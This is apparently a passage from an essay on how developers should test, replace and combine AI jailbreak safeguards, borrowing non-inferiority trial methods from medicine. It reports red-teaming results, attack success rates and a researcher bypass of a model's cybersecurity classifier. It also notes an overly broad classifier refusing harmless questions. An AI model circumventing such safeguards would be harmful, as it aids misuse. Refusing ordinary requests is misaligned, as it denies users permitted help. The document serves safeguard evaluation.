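| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| All three | 94.2% | −9.9% |

Used alone, Prompt Guard 2 gives the least protection of the three classifiers, so a developer using WildGuard would reject it as a replacement. Added to WildGuard, it improves protection with no further measured loss of quality. The two weaker classifiers together beat WildGuard alone on both protection and quality.

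The averages hide large differences between attacks. Prompt Guard 2 alone had no apparent effect on one attack on Vicuna, which achieved 94% of its goals with it and 91% without it. Yet adding it to WildGuard reduced that attack's success rate from 60% to 43%. A likely reason is that the attack had 80 queries per goal and needed only one to succeed. Blocking some queries makes little difference when many others get through, but it can stop the attack when WildGuard has already blocked most of them. A different attack succeeded 3% of the time against WildGuard, with or without Prompt Guard 2.

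The value of an addition also depends on what is already in place. A short safety reminder in the prompt cut attack success by 18% on its own. When Luo and Han added it to two classifiers that check answers, the average reduction in attack success stayed at 83.7%, while the loss in answer quality grew from 7.4% to 9.2%. In a combination of five classifiers, the same reminder raised the reduction from 95.9% to 97.4%.

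Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are old models too, so Luo and Han tried three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combinations still cut attack success by 85% to 100%. Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard blocked 1.2% of 250 harmless requests chosen to lie near the boundary with harmful ones, while the two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8%. But Luo and Han didn't test the individual safeguards on the newer models, so a developer can't tell which safeguards still helped.

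They also chose the best safeguards for each stage, such as screening requests or checking answers, before combining the stages. They acknowledge that this could miss two mediocre safeguards that work well together. A developer that rejects every new method that performs worse than the one already in use could likewise miss a method that works well alongside it.

### Testing the incumbent, the challenger and both

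Cunningham and colleagues published a small test of the kind a developer needs, using their recorded red-teaming exchanges. They compared a detector that reads Claude's internal activity, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together, each set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The detector alone was slightly weaker than the classifier, so replacing the classifier with it would have slightly weakened protection. Averaging the two scores stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than pairing the classifier with a second, smaller one, so the detector was the better addition.

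With the detector as a first stage, the combination stopped more attacks on that data than the classifier alone and used about one-hundredth of the computation. However, the attacks were old, and Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight the two scores using the same data on which they reported the results. Equal weights did almost as well, so that choice probably matters little.

A test meant to inform a deployment decision should let attackers adapt to each of three arrangements: the incumbent alone, the challenger alone, and both combined. Comparing the combination with the incumbent alone shows whether to add the challenger, and comparing it with the challenger alone shows whether the incumbent is still worth keeping. A direct comparison between the incumbent and the challenger is enough to decide only if the developer can run just one of them. Testers should also run the attacks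 several times on an unprotected copy of the model to measure how much the results vary between runs.

All three arrangements should be compared at the same false refusal rate. Two classifiers together usually refuse more than either alone, so part of any improvement may come from being stricter. The developer could get that part by lowering the incumbent's threshold instead. Suppose attackers achieve 10% of their goals against the incumbent and 3% against both methods together, but the pair refuses more harmless requests. After the developer relaxes the pair's thresholds to match the incumbent's false refusal rate, the 3% might become 6%. Adding the challenger would then reduce attackers' success by 4 percentage points, rather than the 7 measured before the adjustment.

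Two classifiers usually need more computing power than one, so a fair test should also give the incumbent alone the same computing budget as the pair, perhaps by using a larger version of it. If the larger version does as well as the pair, the developer has little reason to maintain two systems.

The test is easiest to run when one method is alignment training and the other is a classifier, because the developer can switch the classifier on and off for both the trained model and a helpful-only model. If both methods are alignment training, testing them together takes a third training run, and the result may depend on which method comes first.

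## Is it enough to show that a new method is no worse?

A developer may want a challenger because it needs much less computing power than the incumbent or refuses fewer harmless requests. If it also stops as many attacks, switching is worthwhile, and the developer doesn't need to show that it stops more. Medical researchers accept similar trades. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, suggest that researchers developing a drug to prevent tuberculosis might give up a little effectiveness for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects.

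The advantage has to be real, though. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found a substantial number in which the new treatment's side benefit was unclear or only theoretical. Designers expected one dissolving implant for heart arteries to require a shorter course of medication than conventional stents and to cause fewer late clots, but these benefits did not appear. Before accepting slightly weaker protection in return for fewer refusals, a developer should confirm on live traffic that the new method refuses less.

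The developer also can't show that two methods match just by finding no significant difference between them. Suppose it runs 200 attacks against each, and four get past the incumbent and eight get past the challenger. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points in the challenger's favor to 5.3 points against it, so the challenger could be much worse. With only 20 attacks on each method, the developer would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

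### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. Let p₁ be the incumbent's true attack success rate, p₂ the challenger's, and M the margin. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: p₂ − p₁ ≥ M (the challenger is worse by M or more)
- Alternative hypothesis: p₂ − p₁ < M (the challenger is better, equal, or worse by less than M)

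The developer assumes that the challenger is unacceptably worse and needs evidence to reject that assumption, so a tiny test no longer makes it easier for the challenger to pass. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the upper end is below M. A challenger that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. The table shows possible results with a margin of one point.

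| 95% interval for the challenger's rate minus the incumbent's | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.2 points | Better, and therefore also non-inferior |
| −0.5 to +0.6 points | Non-inferior |
| +0.2 to +0.8 points | Non-inferior, but worse |
| −0.4 to +1.5 points | Non-inferiority not shown |

A non-inferior method can still be worse, because the margin allows a small loss. Schumi and Wittes note that researchers can use the same confidence interval to test for superiority without a statistical penalty, provided they chose the margin beforehand.

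Whether a new method passes can depend on the margin. When Anthropic's production-grade classifier was compared with its last-generation one, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new classifier's vulnerability rate to the old one's ran from 0.006 to 1.8. The new classifier would have passed a test that allowed up to twice as many vulnerabilities per query and failed one that allowed up to 1.5 times as many. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose whether the new method passes.

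### How medicine chooses a margin

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect the old drug is assumed to have over a placebo. Researchers usually set it at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that effect in earlier placebo-controlled trials. A new drug that is worse than the old one by less than M1 has at least some effect. M2 is smaller and is the largest loss of effect doctors would accept.

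The FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. Doctors decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

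Requiring a challenger to keep only half of the incumbent's effect is a bad rule when the incumbent is a strong safeguard. If attackers achieve 80% of their goals against an unprotected model and 2% against the incumbent, the incumbent's effect is 78 points. A challenger could lose half of that and let attackers achieve 41% of their goals. Schumi and Wittes make the same point about a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. An oral vaccine that prevented 48% would be far better than nothing, but few parents would want it.

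Even a one-point margin allows successful attacks to rise by half, from 2% to 3%, although the new method would still keep almost 99% of the incumbent's 78-point effect. The rise in attacks seems more relevant, because the harm depends on how many attacks succeed.

The FDA recommends stricter margins when a treatment failure is irreversible. It also cites a 1995 US government statement that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, or if it is contagious and could seriously harm other people. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with weapons resembles both cases, so its margin should be very small. For a filter that catches crude language, a developer could reasonably accept a larger loss in return for fewer refusals.

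A margin in percentage points can also become too generous if the underlying rate falls. Deaths among untreated heart attack patients were declining as general care improved, so a 2.1-point benefit was no longer realistic. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA used a ratio instead. The trial had to show that deaths were less than 1.14 times as frequent as with the existing drug, and the upper limit of its estimate was 1.104. If an incumbent safeguard let through only 0.5% of test attacks, a one-point margin would allow a challenger to let through three times as many. A developer could set both kinds of limit, for example by requiring the challenger's rate to be at most one point higher than the incumbent's and at most 1.5 times as high.

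Showing that a new method is no worse than the old one is useful only if the old one has a proven effect. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that showing two unproven therapies to be equivalent typically does little to advance knowledge. A safeguard can come into wide use without good evidence, as bone marrow transplants did, and showing that a new method matches it would then tell a developer very little.

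### How many attacks the test needs

Suppose the incumbent lets through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, the margin is one percentage point, and the challenger is in truth exactly as good. The number of prompts needed for each method is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Here p is the attack success rate shared by both methods. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a challenger that is one percentage point worse to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an equally good challenger an 80% chance of passing. With p at 0.02 and M at 0.01, n is about 3,100, so about 62 attacks would get past each method on average. If exactly 62 got past the incumbent, the challenger would pass with up to 70.

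The margin matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of prompts. A margin of 0.1 percentage points, which might suit more dangerous requests, would take about 308,000 prompts per method. The number also depends heavily on how good the challenger really is. If the challenger lets through 1.5% of attacks, the developer needs only about 1,200 prompts per method to show that it is no worse, compared with about 10,800 to show that it is better. If it lets through 2.5%, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 13,800 to show that it is no worse.

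Running both methods on the same prompts can reduce these numbers. A prompt that both methods stop, or that gets past both, doesn't help to separate them. The required number is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / M²

Here d is the share of prompts that get past exactly one method. It shrinks as the two methods' failures overlap.

| Share of each method's failures that the other also has | Prompts that get past only one method | Prompts needed |
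|---|---|---|
| 2% (chance alone) | 3.9% | 3,100 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1,600 |
| 75% | 1.0% | 800 |

Even if the two methods miss the same attacks no more often than chance would produce, the developer needs 3,100 different prompts in total instead of 6,200. The last figure in the table is rough, because the methods would give different results on only about eight prompts. Two AI classifiers often miss the same attacks, so adding the second to the first helps little, but testing it as a replacement takes fewer prompts.

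These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but 3,100 variations on 50 techniques would not be. Also, if people wrote the attacks to beat the incumbent, the challenger may pass for that reason alone.

In a test with adaptive attackers, the developer has to count attackers instead of prompts. If 10% of attackers could break each classifier and the margin were five percentage points, the developer would need about 565 attackers per group for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

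### A test too weak to reveal any difference

A non-inferiority test is misleading if it lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. Trials in some areas of medicine often lack it. The FDA says that even well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after heart attacks, only a few showed a significant benefit.

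A test of safeguards lacks assay sensitivity if the attacks are weak. Suppose they succeed 2.5% of the time against an unprotected model and 2% of the time with the incumbent. A challenger that blocks nothing would be half a percentage point worse than the incumbent, which is within the one-point margin. With 3,100 prompts per method, this challenger would pass about 26% of the time. With 13,800, it would pass about 80% of the time, so a larger test would make a useless method more likely to pass.

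Careless work also makes a finding of non-inferiority more likely, because most mistakes make two methods look more alike. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Something similar could happen in a live test of two classifiers if the same attacker has accounts in both groups.

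A poor judge can also hide a difference. Suppose the challenger really lets through 3.5% of attacks and the incumbent 2%, but the judge detects only 60% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms. The measured rates are then 2.1% and 1.2%, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, and a large enough test would show the challenger to be non-inferior.

The main remedy is to also test an unprotected copy of the model. Schumi and Wittes report that the European Medicines Agency recommends the medical equivalent, adding a placebo group to non-inferiority trials wherever possible. A couple of hundred prompts would usually be enough to show whether the attacks work at all. If the unprotected copy complies with 80% of them and the model using the incumbent method complies with 2%, the test can at least distinguish a protected model from an unprotected one.

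The test may still be unable to tell good protection from slightly worse protection. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a more general check for teams that have to compare models without a labeled safety test, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a model for public-service guidance. Scores should reflect a known safety difference, depend mainly on the model being tested rather than on the judge, and remain stable when the team repeats the test. A developer comparing classifiers could create a known difference by loosening a copy of the incumbent until it blocks noticeably fewer attacks. If the test can't distinguish the loosened copy from the original, finding that the challenger is non-inferior means little.

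### An incumbent that no longer works as well

Researchers who use old trials to set a margin assume that the old treatment still works as well as it did in those trials. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption and gives ACE inhibitors as an example. They reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where most patients' only other drugs were diuretics and digoxin. Patients now usually take other effective drugs as well, so nobody knows how much an ACE inhibitor still adds.

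Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, looked for such changes in 236 combined analyses covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the analyses, later trials tended to find smaller effects. Duro and colleagues estimate that the newest trial's effect was about 12% smaller than the earlier trials had suggested, but the evidence for that figure is fairly weak because its confidence interval just includes no shrinkage. Some of the decline may also have come from early trials overstating the benefit rather than from treatments losing their effect. Either way, a margin taken from the early trials would be too wide.

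A safeguard's effect can shrink because the model it protects improves. Suppose attackers succeed 80% of the time against a model without its classifier and 2% of the time with it. Better alignment training then lowers the first rate to 3% and leaves the second at 2%, so the classifier's effect falls from 78 points to one. If a replacement is allowed to be up to one point worse than the classifier, it would once have had to keep nearly all of the classifier's benefit, but now it could pass without having any effect.

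The incumbent's effect can also shrink because attackers learn. Schumi and Wittes describe a similar problem in treating infections: organisms become resistant to older drugs, so each new drug is compared with a weaker one. If attackers now achieve 30% of their goals against a classifier that once held them to 2%, a challenger that lets through 30% is non-inferior to it. That result is correct, but anyone who still relies on the incumbent's original 2% would badly overestimate the challenger.

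Developers can largely avoid this problem by measuring the incumbent again. Old published figures make poor baselines, and developers can run the incumbent and an unprotected copy of the model on current attacks in an afternoon. They should do this in a pilot before the main test, so that they can still set the margin in advance. If the pilot shows that the incumbent now lets through 30% of attacks, they need a method that is better than the incumbent, not just no worse.

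### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer replaces its classifier three times, and each replacement raises the attack success rate by one percentage point, from 2% to 5% in total. The developer never accepted a loss of more than one point at a time, but two and a half times as many attacks now succeed. Medical researchers call this biocreep. It can happen when they compare drug B with drug A, then drug C with drug B, but never compare C with A.

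Well-run tests make the extreme case unlikely, because a method that is a full percentage point worse should pass only 2.5% of the time. A method that is only slightly worse passes more often. If each new classifier were half a point worse than the last and the developer used 13,800 prompts per method each time, there would be about a 37% chance that all three would pass. If they did, the attack success rate would have risen from 2% to 3.5%.

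Flawed tests make larger losses possible. Mo and colleagues simulated a series of four drugs, the last of which was 40% less effective than the original standard. When 30% of participants in each trial switched to the other treatment, that drug had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard.

The evidence on whether biocreep happens in practice is mixed. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected 174 trials and simulated each one 10,000 times to estimate how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the old one. The answer depends on how good new treatments are to begin with. In their middle scenario, 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse than the old one, and for those that passed, the median chance of being worse was 56%. The typical margin was wide, at 10 percentage points for trials with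 a yes-or-no outcome.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from 63 registered trials. The new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average, so Beryl and Vach considered a general decline "not imminent, at least on average". They still warned that some worse treatments could win approval.

These findings are compatible, because the simulations show what the margins would allow and the registered trials show what happened. If new treatments are at least as good as old ones on average, the most optimistic simulation is probably the closest to reality. About 36% of the treatments that passed in that simulation were worse, so the average treatment would still improve. But neither study followed a series of replacements for the same treatment, where biocreep would appear. The cardiology review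 describes biocreep as a major concern for stents and heart valves, because manufacturers often test each generation only against the previous one, and some margins allow more than 1.5 times as many bad outcomes.

AI safeguards show no clear sign of biocreep so far, and Anthropic's red-teaming results, if anything, suggest the opposite. But the conditions for it exist. Developers replace safeguards much faster than doctors replace drugs, and they have strong reasons to choose versions that cost less and refuse less.

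To prevent biocreep, Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original drug, not only on the latest comparison. A developer could similarly limit the total loss across all generations to one point. In the example above, the second classifier would reach that limit, and the third, at 4%, would exceed it.

A developer can also store the original classifier and run it against each new set of attacks. This would show whether its successors have lost any of its abilities. But attackers may have learned to beat the original, which would make any successor look good beside it, so the developer also needs a fixed limit on how many current attacks may succeed. If the original reads a model's internal activity, it may not work on a newer model, and this approach doesn't work for alignment training at all.

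### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest thing to a non-inferiority rule in AI regulation is probably a provision in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text.

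The Code lets a developer skip some requirements if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

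The developer then compares the two models separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On quick, up-to-date tests of general and risk-related abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
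- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model or a helpful-only version of it. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer has to justify its use of the rule to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the requirements it skipped.

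This resembles a non-inferiority test, but it mainly checks whether the new model is no more capable than the old one. A developer could replace a model's classifier without changing the model's scores on the ability tests. Only the third condition covers the safeguards, and it requires that the developer know of no important difference. A developer that ran only a weak test, or none, might not know of a difference that exists.

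The Code also sets no numerical margin or confidence level. It requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, but that means extra caution, whereas a non-inferiority margin is how much worse the new method is allowed to be. The ability tests must meet the Code's general standards for evaluations, and its glossary mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show that a result is sound. A developer could run a proper non-inferiority test under the Code, but the Code doesn't clearly require one.

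Biocreep also seems possible under these rules. The Code doesn't explicitly state whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could compare each model only with its predecessor and disregard a minor increase in ability each time.

The Code's preamble is more relevant to replacing a safeguard. It says that if developers can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting those means too. It doesn't say how to demonstrate equal safety.

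Company frameworks don't seem to fill this gap. METR (2025) published a template framework with a section on similarly safe or safer models, but it is not any company's policy. No major developer appears to have published a numerical margin for replacing one safeguard with another.

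## What does it cost to wait, and what does it cost to switch too soon?

While a developer tests a new safety method, the current one keeps letting through attacks that the new one might have stopped. If the developer switches without testing and the new method is worse, more attacks succeed than before. Whether waiting or switching too soon does more harm depends mainly on how likely the new method is to be better, how long the test takes and how easily the developer can switch back.

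### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose attackers make 1,000 harmful attempts a month, and the incumbent stops 90% of them, so 100 succeed. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the challenger stops 95% and a 30% chance that it stops only 80%. Switching would therefore mean 50 fewer successful attempts a month in the good case and 100 more in the bad case.

If the developer switches immediately and permanently, it prevents an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 successful attempts a month, or 60 over a year. If it tests for two months and switches only if the challenger is better, it prevents none during the test and then an average of 0.7 × 50 = 35 a month, or 350 over the remaining ten months. The table adds some variations.

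| Strategy | Successful attempts prevented in a year, on average |
|---|---|
| Switch at once, for good | 60 |
| Test for two months, then decide | 350 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 210 |
| Test for two months, but the test is right only 80% of the time | 220 |
| Switch at once, and switch back after two months if the challenger is worse | 360 |

Each month of testing means 35 fewer attempts are prevented. Even so, a perfectly accurate test is better than switching immediately if it takes less than about ten months. A two-month test is better than switching immediately if it is right more than about 55% of the time.

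Researchers often design a test with a 2.5% chance of passing a worse method and a 20% chance of missing a better one. A two-month test with those error rates would prevent about 273 attempts. Extending it to four months would cut the chance of missing a better method to 5%, but the longer wait would lower the total prevented to 260. The developer could instead keep the test at two months and reach the same 5% by raising the chance of passing a worse method to 20%. That would also prevent about 273 attempts, because the two errors do about the same harm in this example.

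A test is also worth less if the developer will soon replace the challenger. Over T months, switching immediately prevents 5T attempts and testing first prevents 35(T − 2). Testing first prevents more attempts only if T is more than about 2.3.

Switching first and going back if necessary does slightly better than testing first, because the developer benefits from a good challenger from the first day. But the 360 assumes that the developer can spot a worse challenger after two months of live use. That is realistic for refusals, because users complain about them, but live traffic is poor evidence about rare and serious misuse. If the developer needed five months to notice the problem, the total would fall to 270.

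If every successful attempt has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe, the strategy that prevents the most attempts is also the safest, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself favor waiting. The answer changes if the challenger might fail in a new way. Suppose the bad version has a hidden flaw with a 1% chance each month of causing a disaster as harmful as 100,000 ordinary successes. Switching at once and going back after two months then adds an expected harm of 0.3 × 2 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 600, which outweighs the 360. A test that finds the flaw before the switch avoids this added harm.

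The same reasoning can favor switching quickly. If attackers had just found such a flaw in the method already in use, every month of waiting would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary successful attacks. The developer can often avoid choosing between waiting and switching by running both methods during the test, though this causes more refusals and uses more computing power.

### Why a better method may not displace the one in use

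Even when a new method does better in a test, the developer may keep the existing one, which has work and experience behind it that the new one lacks. Engineers have retrained the existing method on its own mistakes, adjusted its thresholds to real traffic and written other software that relies on its output. Reviewers have learned which of its alarms to take seriously. The developer may also have described it in documents that auditors check.

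*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can give one an early lead, which attracts more adopters, and the economy can become locked in to a technology that isn't the most efficient. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to change that. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. B would be better if enough people used it, but each newcomer gains more from A.

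Suppose a well-tuned safeguard already in use stops 90% of 1,000 monthly attempts, while a challenger stops 85% today and would improve steadily to 95% over a year of similar tuning. A fair test today would favor the existing safeguard by five points. If the developer switched anyway, the losses in the first half of the year would cancel the gains in the second. After the first year, the challenger would stop 50 more attempts a month than the existing safeguard.

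The economist Robin Cowan applied the idea to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most power reactors are cooled by ordinary "light" water. The US Navy had developed this design for submarines, so it had a long head start when power companies began to buy reactors. Cowan argued that possibly better designs never caught up. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, and factors outside the technology largely decided the outcome.

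Liebowitz and Margolis are the main critics of such stories. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices can be hard to reverse, but point out that the choice may have been as good as any other, or that nobody could have known it was worse. They see a failure only where people could have identified a better option that was worth its full cost and didn't take it. A company that keeps old machinery because running it costs less than buying and running new machinery is behaving sensibly. By that standard, the dominance of light-water reactors is a failure only if buyers had a better design available that was worth the cost of developing.

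Liebowitz and Margolis also expect such failures to be rare, because the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidizing its first users. They reject one of the most popular examples, in which the VHS video format beat a superior rival, Betamax, by luck. They say the two formats were technically similar, except that VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer, which buyers wanted.

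David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that this definition almost guarantees that serious failures will be scarce, because if everyone would gain from a change even after paying all its costs, rational people would usually have made it already. But a mistake that is now too expensive to undo may have been cheap to avoid at the start, and the money spent working around it is also a loss. David recommends delaying commitments that are hard to reverse to gather more information, as long as the expected value of that information exceeds the cost of waiting. He doesn't want governments to pick winners.

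Neither side's argument fits AI safeguards perfectly. A developer often owns both the current method and its possible replacement, so it can pay for a year of tuning if it expects to benefit, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. But it doesn't suffer all the harm from a bad choice. A false refusal annoys a paying customer, but a successful attack may harm someone who has no dealings with the developer. Developers are therefore likely to be quick to adopt methods that refuse less or cost less, and slower to adopt methods whose only advantage is that they stop more harm.

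### How quickly developers have replaced their methods

Developers have replaced safety methods quickly since 2025, at least where they have published enough to tell. OpenAI moved from refusal training to safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic announced its first Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 and had developed three successors by January 2026. The first generation added about 23% to computing costs, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this added cost and the refusal rate limited its practical use.

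The pace increased after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable's safeguards | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier, 22 days after launch | Block a reported attack |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier, 59 days after launch | Refuse fewer harmless requests |
| By September 1 | Revised cybersecurity safeguards, two months after the previous change | Refuse fewer harmless requests |

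The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier with the government's help.

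The replacement classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic doesn't say how often other attacks succeed against each version, so we can't tell whether the new classifier is better in general or mainly against that technique.

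Keeping the model offline may also have had little benefit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Meanwhile, users lost access to the model for almost three weeks. The opening example leaves out this loss, which occurs whenever a developer keeps a model offline until a new safeguard is ready.

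Anthropic avoided a similar delay in biology by launching with a very broad classifier and narrowing it later. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, at first, even the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. The advantage of starting with strict safeguards is that most early mistakes are refusals, which users notice and the developer can correct, whereas help with a weapon might go unnoticed and can't be undone.

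The strictness still had a downside. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

These cases fit the prediction about incentives. Anthropic made two of the three changes to reduce refusals. The third mainly increased blocking, and Anthropic made it after a government order had taken the model offline. But three changes by one company are weak evidence, and the January 2026 classifiers were meant to stop more attacks as well as to cut costs and refusals.

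A company can also be locked into a method that it updates often. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, it rewrote a set of rules and produced new training data from them, the same approach it used to build the first Constitutional Classifiers. The approach may have lasted because it works, or because the company has the staff and tools for it. To find out, someone would have to give a different kind of safeguard a similar amount of development and then compare the two.

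### Do laws and audits favor the incumbent?

State laws on advanced AI mostly let developers choose their own safety methods. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and judges whether its measures are adequate. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the rule should barely delay replacing a safeguard.

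Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from January 2028, under a law that takes effect in January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

These audits could favor an incumbent method even though the law doesn't name one. If a company's framework promises a particular kind of classifier, replacing it means revising the document, explaining the change and giving the auditor new evidence. A company that promises to keep attackers' success rate below a stated level can change methods more easily. The EU Code could also favor incumbents, since a developer that keeps its old safeguards can more easily argue that a new model is similarly safe.

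Companies name methods in their plans. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed safeguards that included real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. It also wrote that their effectiveness might change and that it would keep checking whether they were sufficient, which leaves room to replace them.

Industry standards could become more restrictive than the law. In *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, Klein (2010) quotes a review of a book on railway gauges (the distances between the rails). According to the review, builders lacked perfect foresight, but some understood that early adoption would attract more adoption and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. AI companies drafting a shared standard have a similar opportunity.

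Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. These criteria can apply to any safeguard, so the standard wouldn't obviously favor the method already in wide use.

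### When to keep a proven incumbent

A safety system that has faced attackers for a year has weaknesses its developer knows about and can watch for. A new system may have faults that tests of its decisions would not reveal, such as the software error in Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming. The new system's test results may also be inflated if the developer picked it as the best of many candidates.

Frequent replacement also makes each method harder to evaluate. Anthropic would have needed to red-team its production-grade classifier several times as much to distinguish it reliably from the older one. A developer that replaces each classifier after two months may never collect enough evidence to know whether its safeguards are improving.

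An incumbent's good record shows only how it performed against past attackers on past models. Attackers learn, and a failure does more damage when the model behind the safeguard is more capable. If the harm from each successful attempt doubled in six months, a delay at the end of that period would do twice as much harm as the same delay at the start. Wide use doesn't prove quality either, as the bone marrow transplants showed.

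The case for keeping the method already in use is strong only if it has recently held up against capable attackers who adapted to it. Without such a test, the developer knows less about the method than its long use suggests, and should be more willing to try an alternative. If a failure would cause only mild harm, the developer can switch early and watch the results. If a failure could be catastrophic, the developer should first run the new method alongside the old one, and remove the old one only after attackers have tested the new one alone.

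### Lowering both costs

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad switch if the developer can go back to the old method. For a classifier, that means keeping the old one running and up to date, and deciding beforehand what result would trigger a return. Alignment training is harder to reverse, because the developer has to either train again or bring back an older model and lose the newer one's other improvements. Testing before the switch is therefore more valuable there.

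A continuously running test would shorten the delay by letting new methods enter as soon as they are ready. In medicine, platform trials do this by comparing several treatments for one disease with a shared control group. Researchers can add new treatments while the trial is running and drop ineffective ones under rules fixed in advance. REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments, was already running when COVID-19 appeared, so researchers could add COVID-19 treatments without setting up a new trial.

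Sharing a control group also takes fewer attackers. In the earlier example of a non-inferiority test, each group needed about 565. Testing three challengers separately would take six groups, or 3,390 attackers. Sharing one incumbent group reduces that to four groups, or 2,260 attackers. Making the incumbent group √3 times as large as each challenger group gives the same precision with about 2,110.

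Standard care may improve during a long platform trial, so researchers have to compare each new treatment with control patients from the same period. For safeguards, this means continuing to attack the incumbent for as long as challengers are joining. If a challenger replaces the incumbent, the organizers should keep testing the old one too, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. Platform trials also take a long time to plan, and a standing test of safeguards would have to be set up before anyone urgently needed it.

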